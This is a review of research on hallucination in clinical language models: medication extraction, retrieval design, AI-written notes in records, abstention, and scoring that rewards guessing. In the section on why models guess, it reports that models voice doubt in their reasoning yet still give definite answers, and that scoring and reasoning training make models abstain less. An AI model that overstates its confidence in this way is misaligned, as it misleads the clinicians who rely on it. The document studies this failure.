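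*MedBeads* describes several cases in which a relevant passage may not look relevant. One is a laboratory result that affects the safety of a drug. For the invented patient, a high potassium level would be a reason not to increase lisinopril, which can raise potassium further, but a search for "lisinopril dose" might miss a line that reads "K 5.9". Another is a pair of prescriptions ten years apart, which may belong to the same long treatment although their wording differs. Conversely, an entry for a diagnosis that a doctor has withdrawn can look relevant when it isn't, because it still matches a question about that illness.

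The proposed solution is to connect related entries before anyone asks a question. Each entry in the record becomes a "bead", whose content never changes. To correct an entry, the system adds a new bead that marks the old one as amended or retracted. A program links the beads using written medical rules, such as a rule that kidney tests are relevant to a certain drug. When a guideline changes, the program rebuilds the links.

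To answer a question, the system starts from a few relevant beads and follows their links, normally for one step. It replaces amended entries with their current versions, leaves out retracted ones and checks what the user has permission to see. If it has to drop entries because of a limit on length or on the number of links, it reports which ones.

This report of omissions could help with undocumented facts. Eight passages with no mention of allergies don't show whether the record has no entry or the search missed it. Telling the model that the system left something out could prompt it to abstain. But the report covers only entries that the system could reach through its links, so if a rule is missing, the system could still omit an important result without warning.

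*MedBeads* reports only engineering tests. The software converted the records of 1,135 computer-generated patients into almost a million beads, derived 659,819 links and, after a bug fix, produced identical links each time it rebuilt them. All the links connected entries that merely occurred together, because the test did not include a library of expert medical rules. The data contained no real corrections. No experiment compared a language model's answers with and without the system, so its effect on hallucination is unknown.

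The design could even add to information confusion, because a link can bring guideline text into the prompt along with the patient's results, much like the leaflet in the invented record. The system labels each item's source, but the tests did not measure whether such labels keep a model from mixing up the items.

### Notes that another model wrote

Language models draft some of the notes and summaries in newer records. Each draft is about one patient and may be worded differently each time, so TRACE would often have no template or earlier copy to match it against.

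Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens when other models read AI-written text in patient records. They added such text to the records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a database that predates AI documentation tools. Seven openly available models then read the records and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay.

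One experiment added AI summaries of the patient's earlier notes to the record. The summaries seemed accurate and made up 5% to 50% of the final record. For comparison, the researchers added equal amounts of copied human text or template wording in the same places. At 50%, the main model tested, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, scored 0.43 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with template wording. The effect was modest, about half the normal variation between repeated runs. But at 25%, the output of all seven models overlapped less with the doctors' own summaries with added AI summaries than with copied human text.

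When a model rephrased the copied human notes and kept their content, the results barely changed, so the wording of the AI summaries was not the cause. Template text also did little harm, which is consistent with the small effect of TRACE on extraction. But that text was generic safety and form language, and a list of recommended drugs might be more misleading.

In another experiment, the researchers had a model rephrase one passage in a patient's notes, then add a diagnosis that was not in the record, worded as a possibility. A control version had the same rephrased passage without the diagnosis. Some of the added diagnoses were related to the patient's main illness, meaning that the two often occur together in hospital data, and others were unrelated.

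The main reader carried the related diagnoses into 24.6% of its summaries and the unrelated ones into 16.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both rates count only cases in which the model's summary of the control version did not mention the diagnosis. For the five other models scored on this test, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones.

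The prompt had told the models to keep the notes' expressions of doubt, and almost all of these summaries still called the diagnosis a possibility. At most 0.6% in any group presented it as confirmed. Because the summaries were faithful to the record, checking them against it would not reveal the problem, and overall quality scores did not reveal it either. The two models with the highest accuracy ratings on the original records also repeated the added diagnoses most often.

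A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries from the main reader and judged only 14 of the 24 inserted diagnoses to be errors, meaning open possibilities that the record did not support. Most of the others were reasonable for that patient. The researchers had selected diagnoses with the help of billing codes and searched the notes for their official names and some synonyms, so they could miss a condition that a doctor had recorded under another name or an abbreviation. The rates of 24.6% and 16.1% measure how often a model repeats an inserted possibility, and the rate of actual errors could be higher or lower.

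The main reader repeated 7 of the 14 genuine errors, and the clinician expected 5 of those 7 to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in the patient's care. These figures don't estimate how often the reader repeats errors in general, because the researchers deliberately drew half of the 24 pairs from cases in which the diagnosis had carried over.

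## Extracting a patient's medications and other facts

Once a system has chosen the text, a model can extract facts from it. In 2023, Shekhar and four colleagues at Mendel Health, a US company, described both information confusion and invented answers. They were testing the company's system for extracting facts from cancer patients' records.

### The Mendel Health study

The company's system first converts scanned pages to text and removes names and other identifying details. It divides the text into separate documents, since one file may hold several, and sorts them into types such as pathology reports and SOAP notes. A trained model then tags medical terms, and another identifies the relations between them. The last stage, symbolic reasoning, applies written rules to the tags. The rules use an ontology, a structured catalogue of medical concepts and the relations between them. Because the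 ontology lists lung cancer as a type of cancer, the rules can merge a document that mentions "cancer" with one that mentions "lung cancer", but they treat breast cancer and lung cancer as incompatible.

The test covered 100 patients with colorectal, breast or lung cancer, who had an average of 34 documents each. For each patient, the system had to extract 13 items, including the type and stage of the cancer, surgeries and medications. Only drugs that the patient had received for the current cancer counted as medications.

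Shekhar and colleagues compared four setups. The tagging and rule stages read either the full record, passages that a language model had retrieved to match 31 questions, a generative model's answers to those questions, or both the passages and the answers. One of the questions was "List all the cancer-related medications that the patient took." The table gives the medication results in percent, with GPT-3.5 as the language model.

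| Text that the rule-based system read | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 36.73 | 72.56 | 48.8 |
| Retrieved passages | 36.06 | 72.56 | 48.18 |
| GPT-3.5's answers | 43.19 | 48.72 | 45.79 |
| Passages and answers | 35.52 | 72.56 | 47.70 |

Precision was highest when the rule-based system read only GPT-3.5's answers, even though information confusion adds false drugs to a list and should lower precision. Nearly two in three of the drugs the system reported from the full record were wrong, so GPT-3.5 may have filtered out more false drugs than it added. F1 still fell, because the answers left out many drugs that patients had received.

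In a further test, the researchers removed the tagging and rules and compared GPT-3.5's answers with the correct ones by hand. Its average F1 across the 13 items was 64.72% lower than the rule-based system's, which works out to about 23 compared with 65. It did about as well as the rule-based system only on objective items with a single value, such as the type and stage of cancer.

Shekhar and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to information confusion, invented answers and contradictions between answers. Google's PaLM 2 said in a summary that one patient had breast cancer, then gave lung cancer in its next answer. The researchers did not count these errors, so it is unknown how much of the fall came from information confusion. They also compared their employer's system with a competing approach, and developers have long since replaced GPT-3.5 with much stronger models. The study is a useful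 early description of the two errors, but its figures are a poor guide to how often they occur now.

### Why a drug's name is not enough

Notes mention drugs for many reasons. These invented sentences show some of them:

| Status | Sentence in a note |
|---|---|
| Taking | Continues lisinopril 10 mg daily. |
| Stopped | Stopped lisinopril in March because of a cough. |
| Planned | Will start carvedilol if today's blood tests are normal. |
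| Offered | Discussed spironolactone, she will think about it. |
| Recommended | Guidelines favor adding dapagliflozin. |
| Refused | Declined apixaban. |
| Allergy | Penicillin: rash. |

Only the first sentence is evidence that the patient currently takes the drug. A program that collects drug names would put all seven on the list.

*Systematic Comparative Analysis of Large Pretrained Language Models* (Abdul-Quddoos, Dong and Qian, 2025) used 500 notes in which annotators had marked 9,012 drug mentions. For 1,747 of these, the note described a change, such as starting the drug or raising its dose. The annotators recorded what the change was, when it happened, who initiated it, whether it was certain and whether the note negated it. About 16% of the changes were hypothetical or conditional, so the drug's name appeared next to a word like "start" even though the change might never have happened.

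The researchers tested six small models from the BERT family, which label text instead of generating it. The models found drug names with an average F1 of 0.96, but the best one scored only 0.30 for getting all five labels right. The second measure is strict, and the researchers trained only simple classifiers for the labels, so stronger systems should do better.

A more recent system still did better on drug names than on drug status. Jiang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History*, combined Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with fixed rules to identify drugs in outpatient notes. An audit classed 582 of 1,000 randomly sampled entries as valid drug mentions. In those 582, the system's drug name matched the audit 92% of the time, and its action, such as "start" or "stop", matched 53% of the time. It is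 unclear whether independent human reviewers carried out the audit.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the notes with the structured medication history in the same records. Only 16.7% of the drug mentions had an exact match from the same visit. The share rose to 90.2% when they also accepted matches on ingredient or broad drug class within 30 days either side of the note. But drugs in the same class can differ, so many of these matches may pair different treatments. Because exact matches were uncommon, a researcher who used the structured history as the answer key would mark some correct extractions as errors.

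A prescription list can also differ from what the patient takes. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes an 84-year-old woman whose doctor had prescribed an antibiotic with a note to stop simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, during the course. The system flagged simvastatin as still active. Another patient had type 1 diabetes but no insulin in the general practice record, because a hospital service supplied it. General medical knowledge leads to the right answer here, since people with type 1 diabetes need insulin to survive. A medication list should still mark the insulin as inferred, because the record doesn't give the product or dose.

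Some facts depend on why the patient received a treatment. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) examines a model that divided patients' treatment histories into lines of therapy, or successive courses of treatment. Changes that involved high-dose melphalan (a chemotherapy drug) and a transplant of the patient's own cells made up 8.7% of all treatment changes but 34% of the model's errors. Switches to a different class of drug made up 62.6% of changes and 5.4% of errors. Doctors may plan a transplant from the start or turn to it after a relapse, and records often do not state which.

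### An extraction form for the invented patient

Suppose a model must list every drug, current or past, that the record links to the invented patient. The correct answer is lisinopril, furosemide and apixaban. The model reads the whole file, including the leaflet, and returns lisinopril, furosemide, carvedilol, spironolactone and dapagliflozin.

Two of the five reported drugs are right, so precision is 2/5, or 40%. The model found two of the three correct drugs, so recall is 2/3, or about 67%. F1 is 2 × 0.40 × 0.67 / (0.40 + 0.67), or 50%. If the task covered only current drugs and the answer key left out apixaban because its status is unclear, the same output would have a recall of 100% and an F1 of 57%.

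The bare list of names gives a reader no way to tell the two correct drugs from the three false ones. A form that also asks for each drug's status, date and evidence makes the difference visible. Here is the form filled in correctly for all six drugs in the file:

| Drug | Status | Date | Quoted evidence and its place in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisinopril | Taking | Not stated | "Lisinopril 10 mg once a day" (medication list) |
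| Furosemide | Taking | Not stated | "Furosemide 40 mg once a day" (medication list) |
| Apixaban | Unclear | Clot two years ago, no date for the drug | "clot in left leg two years ago, apixaban" (clinic note) |
| Carvedilol, spironolactone, dapagliflozin | Recommended for patients in general | None | "Standard drugs for heart failure with reduced pumping function include…" (leaflet) |

A program can now use the status to leave out the last row. A model might still enter "taking" for carvedilol and quote the leaflet as evidence, but a doctor who reads the quotation will see that it is not about this patient. A program that only checks whether the quoted words occur in the file would accept the entry, so the program also needs to check which part of the file the words come from.

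If a program removed the leaflet as template text but the model still listed carvedilol, the model would have no sentence to quote. If it made up a quote, a search of the record would not find it.

The form is much less help with omissions. If the model leaves out apixaban, the reviewer has no row to question and must read the record to find the mistake. A genuine quotation can also be out of date, so the date field matters even when, as here, most of it is blank.

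### Medical orders in conversations

The 2025 MEDIQA-OE contest used a similar form. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes the task and the results of the six teams. Each system read the transcript of a simulated consultation and listed the doctor's orders for drugs, laboratory tests, scans and follow-up visits. For each order, it gave the type, a description, the reason and the provenance, meaning the numbers of the transcript lines that support it.

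In the organizers' example, a doctor puts a patient with heart failure on 40 mg a day of Lasix, a brand of furosemide, and orders a blood test for diabetes. The doctor also says to continue omeprazole, a drug for acid reflux. The correct answer leaves out omeprazole because the patient already has a prescription and the doctor does not explicitly renew it, so a system has to recognize what the doctor is doing with each drug.

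The match score is the F1 for finding the right orders, regardless of their details, so both invented and missed orders lower it. The table compares the top two teams with a simple prompt that the organizers wrote.

| System | Match | Reason | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place: GPT-4, very detailed instructions | 81.8 | 29.5 | 63.0 |
| Second place: Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed plan and self-check | 76.4 | 41.3 | 60.4 |
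| Organizers: GPT-4o, simple prompt with one example | 63.6 | 20.4 | 1.0 |

The winning team's instructions gave rules and examples for each type of order and required a fixed output format. An evidence field is useful only if the model fills it in correctly, and the provenance scores show that even the best system often failed to cite the right lines.

Karim and Uzuner (2025), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-OE 2025*, examined the errors of their system, which used a Llama 4 model and placed fifth. In one practice conversation, it listed a follow-up by email in one month, although the answer key contained only medication orders. In the final test, 11 of its order descriptions contained text that was not in the transcript, which the paper attributes to invention or paraphrase. Another 46 orders, or 10.8%, had no provenance.

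A newer model did not automatically do better. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a plain prompt with no examples, and its match score was 70.1. When they supplied the correct orders to their own version of the system, the score was still only 76.4. They attribute the remaining gap to noise in the model's output and the scoring. The scoring program pairs orders by the words they share, so a correct order in different words may fail to match. Medically trained annotators did not fully agree on the orders either, with an agreement of 0.768, where 1 would be perfect. A match score of 80 therefore does not mean that a fifth of the orders would be wrong in practice.

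### When the data already contain the status

Medication reconciliation means comparing a patient's medication lists to find and resolve discrepancies, usually when the patient enters or leaves a hospital. In *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 studies of AI for this work, found in a June 2024 search. Of the 72 studies that used free text, only nine identified changes such as a stopped drug or a new dose.

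Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, tested how well models could list the active drugs of 200 computer-generated patients when the records already labeled each prescription as active, completed or stopped. Llama-3.3-70B did this almost perfectly from the raw data, with a precision of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.996. Smaller models did worse, especially for patients with more than seven to ten active drugs. The layout also mattered. Mistral-7B's F1 rose from 0.72 with the raw data to 0.91 when the drugs appeared in plain sentences, with the active ones under their own heading.

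The models missed active drugs more often than they listed wrong ones. Four models produced usable output in four formats each, and precision was higher than recall in 15 of these 16 combinations of model and format, and equal in the other. But the prompts contained only prescriptions, without leaflets, plans or discussions of treatment, so there was little for a model to confuse with the patient's own drugs. The results suggest that much of the difficulty with real notes is interpreting them.

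In *Customizing Open-Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction across Heterogeneous EHR Systems*, Fei, Turali and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract details of prescriptions for opioid addiction, such as the date, quantity and number of refills. Their best model was exactly right 93.0% of the time. In *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026), models extracted drug names and doses from patients' online posts. The best F1 was 0.969 for drug names but 0.751 for doses, which patients describe in many different ways.

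Part of the measured error comes from mistakes in the data used to score the model. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a model filled in forms from cancer patients' notes, and 83.8% of its test entries matched the routine data. A manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine data were inaccurate.

### Asking the model to reason step by step

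Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It often helps with mathematics, and the reasoning gives a doctor something to check. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested it with 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*. The tasks come from the *BRIDGE* benchmark (2025). In one of them, a model has to find medications in a patient's document and label each as before, during or after the document's date.

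When instructed to reason step by step, 82 of the 95 models had a lower average score. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. The weaker models generally lost more, and no model gained more than 2.2 points.

Losses were larger when the reasoning was longer. The difficulty of the questions may not fully explain this, since scores on the same questions declined much less without the instruction. Losses were smaller when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the source text. One possible explanation is that an early mistake influences everything the model writes after it, including the answer.

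Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to look for errors in other models' reasoning on three tasks that involved diagnosing patients or predicting whether they would die. It found hallucinations in 7.7% of GPT-4o's responses and 25.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's. A clinical expert checked a sample and confirmed about 97% of the hallucinations that o3 flagged. The expert also found that the models had treated past illnesses as current, which is the same mistake as listing a drug the patient has stopped as one they still take. Wu and colleagues define hallucinations as claims "unsupported by the input or medical knowledge", so it is unclear whether a standard drug wrongly attributed to the patient would count.

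The study tested an instruction to write out reasoning, which differs from the built-in reasoning that developers train some models to do. Its results suggest that built-in reasoning helps. Without the instruction, Qwen3-8B scored 40.0 with its thinking mode on and 33.9 with it off. *UW-BioNLP at ChemoTimelines 2025* (2025) also found that thinking mode significantly reduced false positives when Qwen3 models extracted cancer treatments from notes. The models checked each candidate without being told to, and rejected Neulasta, for example, because it boosts white blood cells and does not treat the cancer. This is a good use of general medical knowledge because the model uses it to classify a drug already in the note.

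The MEDIQA-OE results were also mixed. In *EXL Health AI Lab at MEDIQA-OE 2025*, Balachandran, Durgapraveen and colleagues (2025) compared a prompt containing one worked example with a prompt that made the model repeatedly reason and check its work. With the larger of their two models, the one-example prompt averaged 0.549 and the repeated-checking prompt averaged 0.370. The longer procedures sometimes led to fabricated relationships between parts of the conversation. However, the second-placed team also asked for step-by-step analysis and self-criticism, using a stronger model, and had the best score for extracting reasons.

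Specific guidance may be safer than a general request to think. *Automated Extraction of Fluoropyrimidine Treatment and Treatment-Related Toxicities from Clinical Notes* (2025) compared several methods on 236 notes about one class of cancer drugs, and prompts that included examples of typical errors did best. For medication lists, one such example could be listing a drug that was recommended but that the patient does not take.

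### How often a recommendation becomes a fact

None of these scores isolates the error of reporting a recommended drug as one the patient takes. The closest counts concern other facts.

*Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* describes a review of 21 cases in which a model wrongly classified a patient as living in a long-term care facility. In three cases, the note only recommended a future move to rehabilitation or assisted living. In another three, the patient needed help with daily activities, but the note did not explicitly mention a facility. The model apparently inferred that these patients lived in one because such patients often do, which resembles adding carvedilol because a patient has heart failure.

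Bejan and colleagues reviewed 261 reports of side effects from cancer drugs that had been counted as false. In 44 of them (16.9%), the note described the condition as hypothetical, uncertain or possible, or attributed it to someone else. In 186, the patient had the condition, but it had a different cause or no stated cause. Another 22 were real side effects that the human annotators had missed.

In both studies, about one in six false positives occurred because the model treated a possibility or recommendation as fact, although Bejan and colleagues' category also includes conditions that belonged to someone other than the patient. These are shares of the errors, so they do not show how often a model makes this mistake across all patients, and the share could be quite different for medication lists.

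Missing information caused a larger share of the errors in *Large Language Model Approach for Zero-Shot Information Extraction and Clustering*, in which a model extracted tumor sizes from 135 Japanese radiology reports. Of its 36 errors, 23 came from reports that did not give a size, where the correct entry was a blank. The model gave a false size in 22 of the 36 errors.

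## Asking a question the record may not answer

When a radiology report gives no tumor size, the correct entry is a blank, but a blank is too ambiguous as an answer to a doctor's question about allergies.

### Yes, no and not documented

The correct answer to "Is this patient allergic to penicillin?" depends on what the record contains:

| Record | Answer |
|---|---|
| "Penicillin: rash" | Yes |
| "No known allergies" | No, as far as anyone knew on that date |
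| "Allergies: unable to ask, patient confused" | Not documented |
| No entry on allergies | Not documented |

The invented record belongs in the last row. If a form offers only "yes" and "no", records in the last two rows support neither answer, and "no" could lead a doctor to prescribe amoxicillin to a patient who is allergic to it.

A model can also misread a negative statement in the record. *Beyond Multiple-Choice Accuracy* describes an early study that used GPT-4 to identify from clinical notes whether patients had worn a helmet. The model did well in many cases but made errors on negative wording such as "unhelmeted".

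"Not documented" refers only to the text the model received, since retrieval may have missed an allergy list.

### Facts nobody recorded and facts spread across the record

Suppose the record had no allergy entry but included a note from last year that the patient had finished a course of amoxicillin without problems. A doctor could infer from the note that a penicillin allergy is unlikely. A good answer would give this inference with its evidence and still leave the allergy field as "not documented".

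Cohen and colleagues rate from 0 to 5 how likely a consultation is to contain the answer to a question. "Which medication was the patient told to continue?" scores 5 because the transcript clearly contains the answer. Whether a cough is productive or dry scores 3 because the answer may take mild inference. The result of last year's colonoscopy scores 2 because it usually requires outside records, and the exact ejection fraction from a heart scan done elsewhere scores 1. By design, the score does not depend on whether a clinician could guess the answer.

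The evidence needed to answer a question can be spread across many parts of a patient's record. Many hospitals send data on heart procedures to national registries, and trained staff called abstractors answer the registry's questions from each patient's record. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, had a model search three patients' records for every source that might answer each of 168 registry questions. A question about medical history or risk factors had 89 candidate sources on average, and the model reported that it could answer from only 42% of them. A model would be wrong to abstain from such a question just because the first few documents lack the answer.

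### Why models guess

Many tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this encourages guessing, because a guess with any chance of being right scores more on average than "I don't know". Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because a guess still scores better when the search finds nothing.

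They propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. A correct answer still earns one point and an abstention zero. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. At 90%, it would score 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

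The allergy question shows why the choice of answer key matters as well as the penalty. Suppose that 80% (a made-up figure) of patients with no allergy entry have no allergies. The table gives the average score per patient for two responses.

| Scoring method | "No known allergies" | "Not documented" |
|---|---|---|
| True or false of the patient, no penalty | 0.8 | 0 |
| True or false of the patient, t = 0.75 | 0.2 | 0 |
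| True or false of the patient, t = 0.9 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Correct or incorrect about the record, no penalty | 0 | 1 |

Even with a penalty of 3 points, a model would raise its score by writing "no known allergies" in every blank. The last row measures faithfulness to the record, so "not documented" is the right answer there. As in the earlier toy calculation, we can't infer what this record contains from what is true of most patients.

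*Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models* describes Med-HALT, a medical test from 2023 that already subtracted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty, and that the most widely used tests should adopt it, since a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence on how developers train their models.

Their argument shows what the scoring rewards, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Some evidence comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable. It also tested one family of models after successive stages of training, and the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers made them abstain less. Two models with additional training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than comparable models without it. They sometimes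 expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. These results fit the scoring argument, although reasoning training changes much else about a model.

Kalai and colleagues also trace some errors to training, before any scoring takes place. A model trained to reproduce the patterns of ordinary text will make errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, even though its instructions were to answer only if it knew. A patient's allergies are just as arbitrary and would rarely appear in the training text.

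Developers can also change the reward during training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains a model to state its confidence along with its answer. The model earns a point for a correct answer and loses points according to the Brier score, the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. This rewards honest confidence, but the model still gains by offering its best guess, so someone has to decide separately at what confidence to withhold an answer.

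### Asking for evidence that may not exist

A doctor who asks a model for evidence of a disease may get some even if the patient doesn't have the disease. Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues encountered this problem while designing a tool for radiologists (*Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs*, 2023). Radiologists often suspect a diagnosis from a scan but have little time to read the patient's notes. The researchers had two small open models, Flan-T5 XXL and Mistral-Instruct, search the notes for signs of the suspected condition and risk factors for it.

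They compared two ways of asking, using 40 notes from patients who did not have the condition. When a single prompt asked for a yes or no and an explanation, Flan-T5 answered "no" for only 7.5% of the notes and Mistral for 27.9%. Both models answered "no" for all 40 notes when the first prompt asked only for a yes or no, and a second prompt asked for evidence only if the answer was yes. Asking for an explanation may favor "yes" because a "yes" gives the model more to explain.

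None of the patients in this comparison had the condition, so a model that always answered "no" would have done equally well. The models did answer "yes" for other notes in the study, but the 40 notes cannot show how many real cases the two-step version would miss.

Three radiologists then checked 319 pieces of evidence from the two-step version. On average, 9.4% of Flan-T5's evidence and 4.9% of Mistral's was not in the notes. Much of the invented material was plausible. For a patient with suspected demyelination, the loss of the insulating layer around nerve fibers, Flan-T5 reported degeneration of the fibers themselves, and numbness and tingling in the arms and legs. These often accompany demyelination, but the notes mentioned none of them, which makes this an example of information confusion. Mistral reported that another patient had a history of chemoradiation necrosis, tissue death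 caused by cancer treatment, which would have been highly relevant had it been in the record.

Some evidence was real but of little use. One model cited a motorcycle accident as evidence of air inside the skull, because accidents can cause head injuries and head injuries can let air in. Ahsan and colleagues note that such a link may be correct across a population and still provide little evidence about an individual.

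They also tested whether the models' word probabilities could identify invented evidence, and found an AUC above 0.9 for both models. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen piece of real evidence scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The result is promising, but it comes from a small number of invented statements and two models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

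### Newer tests with unanswerable questions

A question can be unanswerable because the database has no place for the information. Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *M3*, tested a system that turns plain-English questions into database queries, using hospital data on 100 patients. With gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, the system correctly answered 93 of 100 answerable questions and declined 69 of 100 unanswerable ones.

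| Response to an unanswerable question | Number |
|---|---|
| Declined | 69 |
| Answered from general medical knowledge | 15 |
| Returned real data that did not match the question | 12 |
| Other, such as asking for clarification | 4 |

The 15 general answers included a summary of the side effects of propofol, an anesthetic. Such a summary may be accurate, and may be useful to a reader who recognizes it as general information, but it counts as an error in the test because it does not come from the database. It becomes dangerous if the reader thinks the patient had those side effects.

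The 12 mismatched answers may be harder to notice because they contain real data. When asked for the invoice numbers of living female patients, the system returned event identifiers from the database and labeled them as invoice numbers. A doctor or researcher would have to inspect the query to find the mistake. Al Attrach and colleagues tested only one model on the unanswerable questions, and stronger models may decline more of them.

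LongHealth, a multiple-choice test based on long fictional patient records, also tests whether a model recognizes when the documents containing the answer are missing. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 61 models on two LongHealth tasks, among other tests. The average scores on the two tasks were 0.829 and 0.802 out of 1, among the highest in the evaluation. Large open models reached about 0.87, while the smallest models scored between 0.57 and 0.70. Averages across models and questions do not show how often a particular model invented an answer when the documents were missing.

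*AbstentionBench* reports less favorable results. On MediQ, a set of medical questions that leave out details about the patient, the models almost never abstained when they should have, even though partial answers and answers with caveats counted as abstentions. In one of the paper's examples, the owner of a dog on 5 mg/kg of prednisone asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight, which is needed to calculate the dose. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the rates may not hold for current models.

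Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested whether offering abstention as an answer choice helps. They made four versions of each multiple-choice question from two medical exam collections, with or without the key details and with or without an option to abstain. Adding the option to abstain increased abstention and the models' measured uncertainty far more than removing the details did. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step had little effect.

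Part of this difference follows from the design, because removing details could not raise the abstention rate when models had no option to abstain. Of the four versions, abstention was highest when the details were missing and the option was present, which is the desired result. But the option also led models to abstain on some questions that included enough detail to answer.

### Hard questions that the record does answer

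Allowing a model to abstain may not be enough. In the main part of their registry study, Matheson and colleagues gave models only the documents that abstractors had judged relevant to each question, and told them to answer if confident and otherwise decline. Claude Haiku 3.5 answered the simpler questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the more complex ones. The test covered 25 patients and 4,214 questions. Two abstractors had independently answered each question. They agreed about 98% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion.

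The models averaged 96.1% accuracy on the simplest questions, which covered medications and whether certain events occurred, and 62.0% on questions about when events occurred. They declined to answer 0.2% of the simplest questions and 4.9% of the timing questions. Overall, they gave nearly 400 wrong answers and declined only 43 questions.

The 62.0% comes from just four timing questions. The models gave the correct date and time of arrival at the hospital only 20% of the time, and of discharge 60% of the time. The ambulance crew, the triage nurse and the billing office may each record a different arrival time, so the model has to decide which one the registry requires. The models also had difficulty with some apparently simple questions, such as whether a patient had ever had a heart attack, which they got right only 68% of the time. They were always right about diabetes and high blood pressure.

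The record contained answers to most of these questions, and the abstractors found them. Abstaining would therefore have been worse than answering correctly, but it would have sent the question to a person instead of putting a wrong entry in the registry. The study comes from employees and advisers of Carta Healthcare, which does this kind of abstraction, and its sample of 25 patients is small.

### False details planted in a case

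A question can also assume something false. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 fictional patient cases and planted one fabricated test, sign or illness in each. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail, for instance by explaining what the result meant.

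Across six models and several settings, this happened in 50% to 82% of cases. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. The prompt added a one-line reminder that the information might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most probable word each time, made no significant difference, so random word choice is unlikely to be the main cause.

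*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) later found that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o. With a single mitigation prompt, the rate fell to 7.67%. GPT-5 could evidently question the details but usually did not unless prompted.

When a model works with records, repeating an unfamiliar detail and elaborating on it are different errors. A summary that repeats "serum neurostatin: raised" from a note is faithful to the note, although it should flag the unfamiliar name. If the summary adds that the result suggests nerve damage, the model has invented that interpretation.

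*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes the 300-case study as unlike real-world use because it misrepresented facts on purpose. Few doctors would write about a test that doesn't exist. Real notes do contain copying errors and outdated statements, but these are usually more believable than a "cardiac spiral sign". Information confusion can also happen in reverse, when a model treats a false statement in one patient's record as general medical advice. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* quotes one of the researchers, Eyal Klang, on a later study in which models could repeat a fabricated recommendation in a discharge note "as if it were standard care".

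### What the remedies cost

Any method that makes a model abstain more often can also make it withhold correct answers, and few of these studies measured both effects. A model that replied "not documented" to every question would never invent an allergy, but it would also fail to report the allergies that are in the record.

An explicit "not documented" option is easy to add, and a form without one can force a false entry. But in the registry study, the models were allowed to decline and rarely did. Machcha and colleagues' results show the opposite risk, that a model will abstain on a complete question it might have answered correctly.

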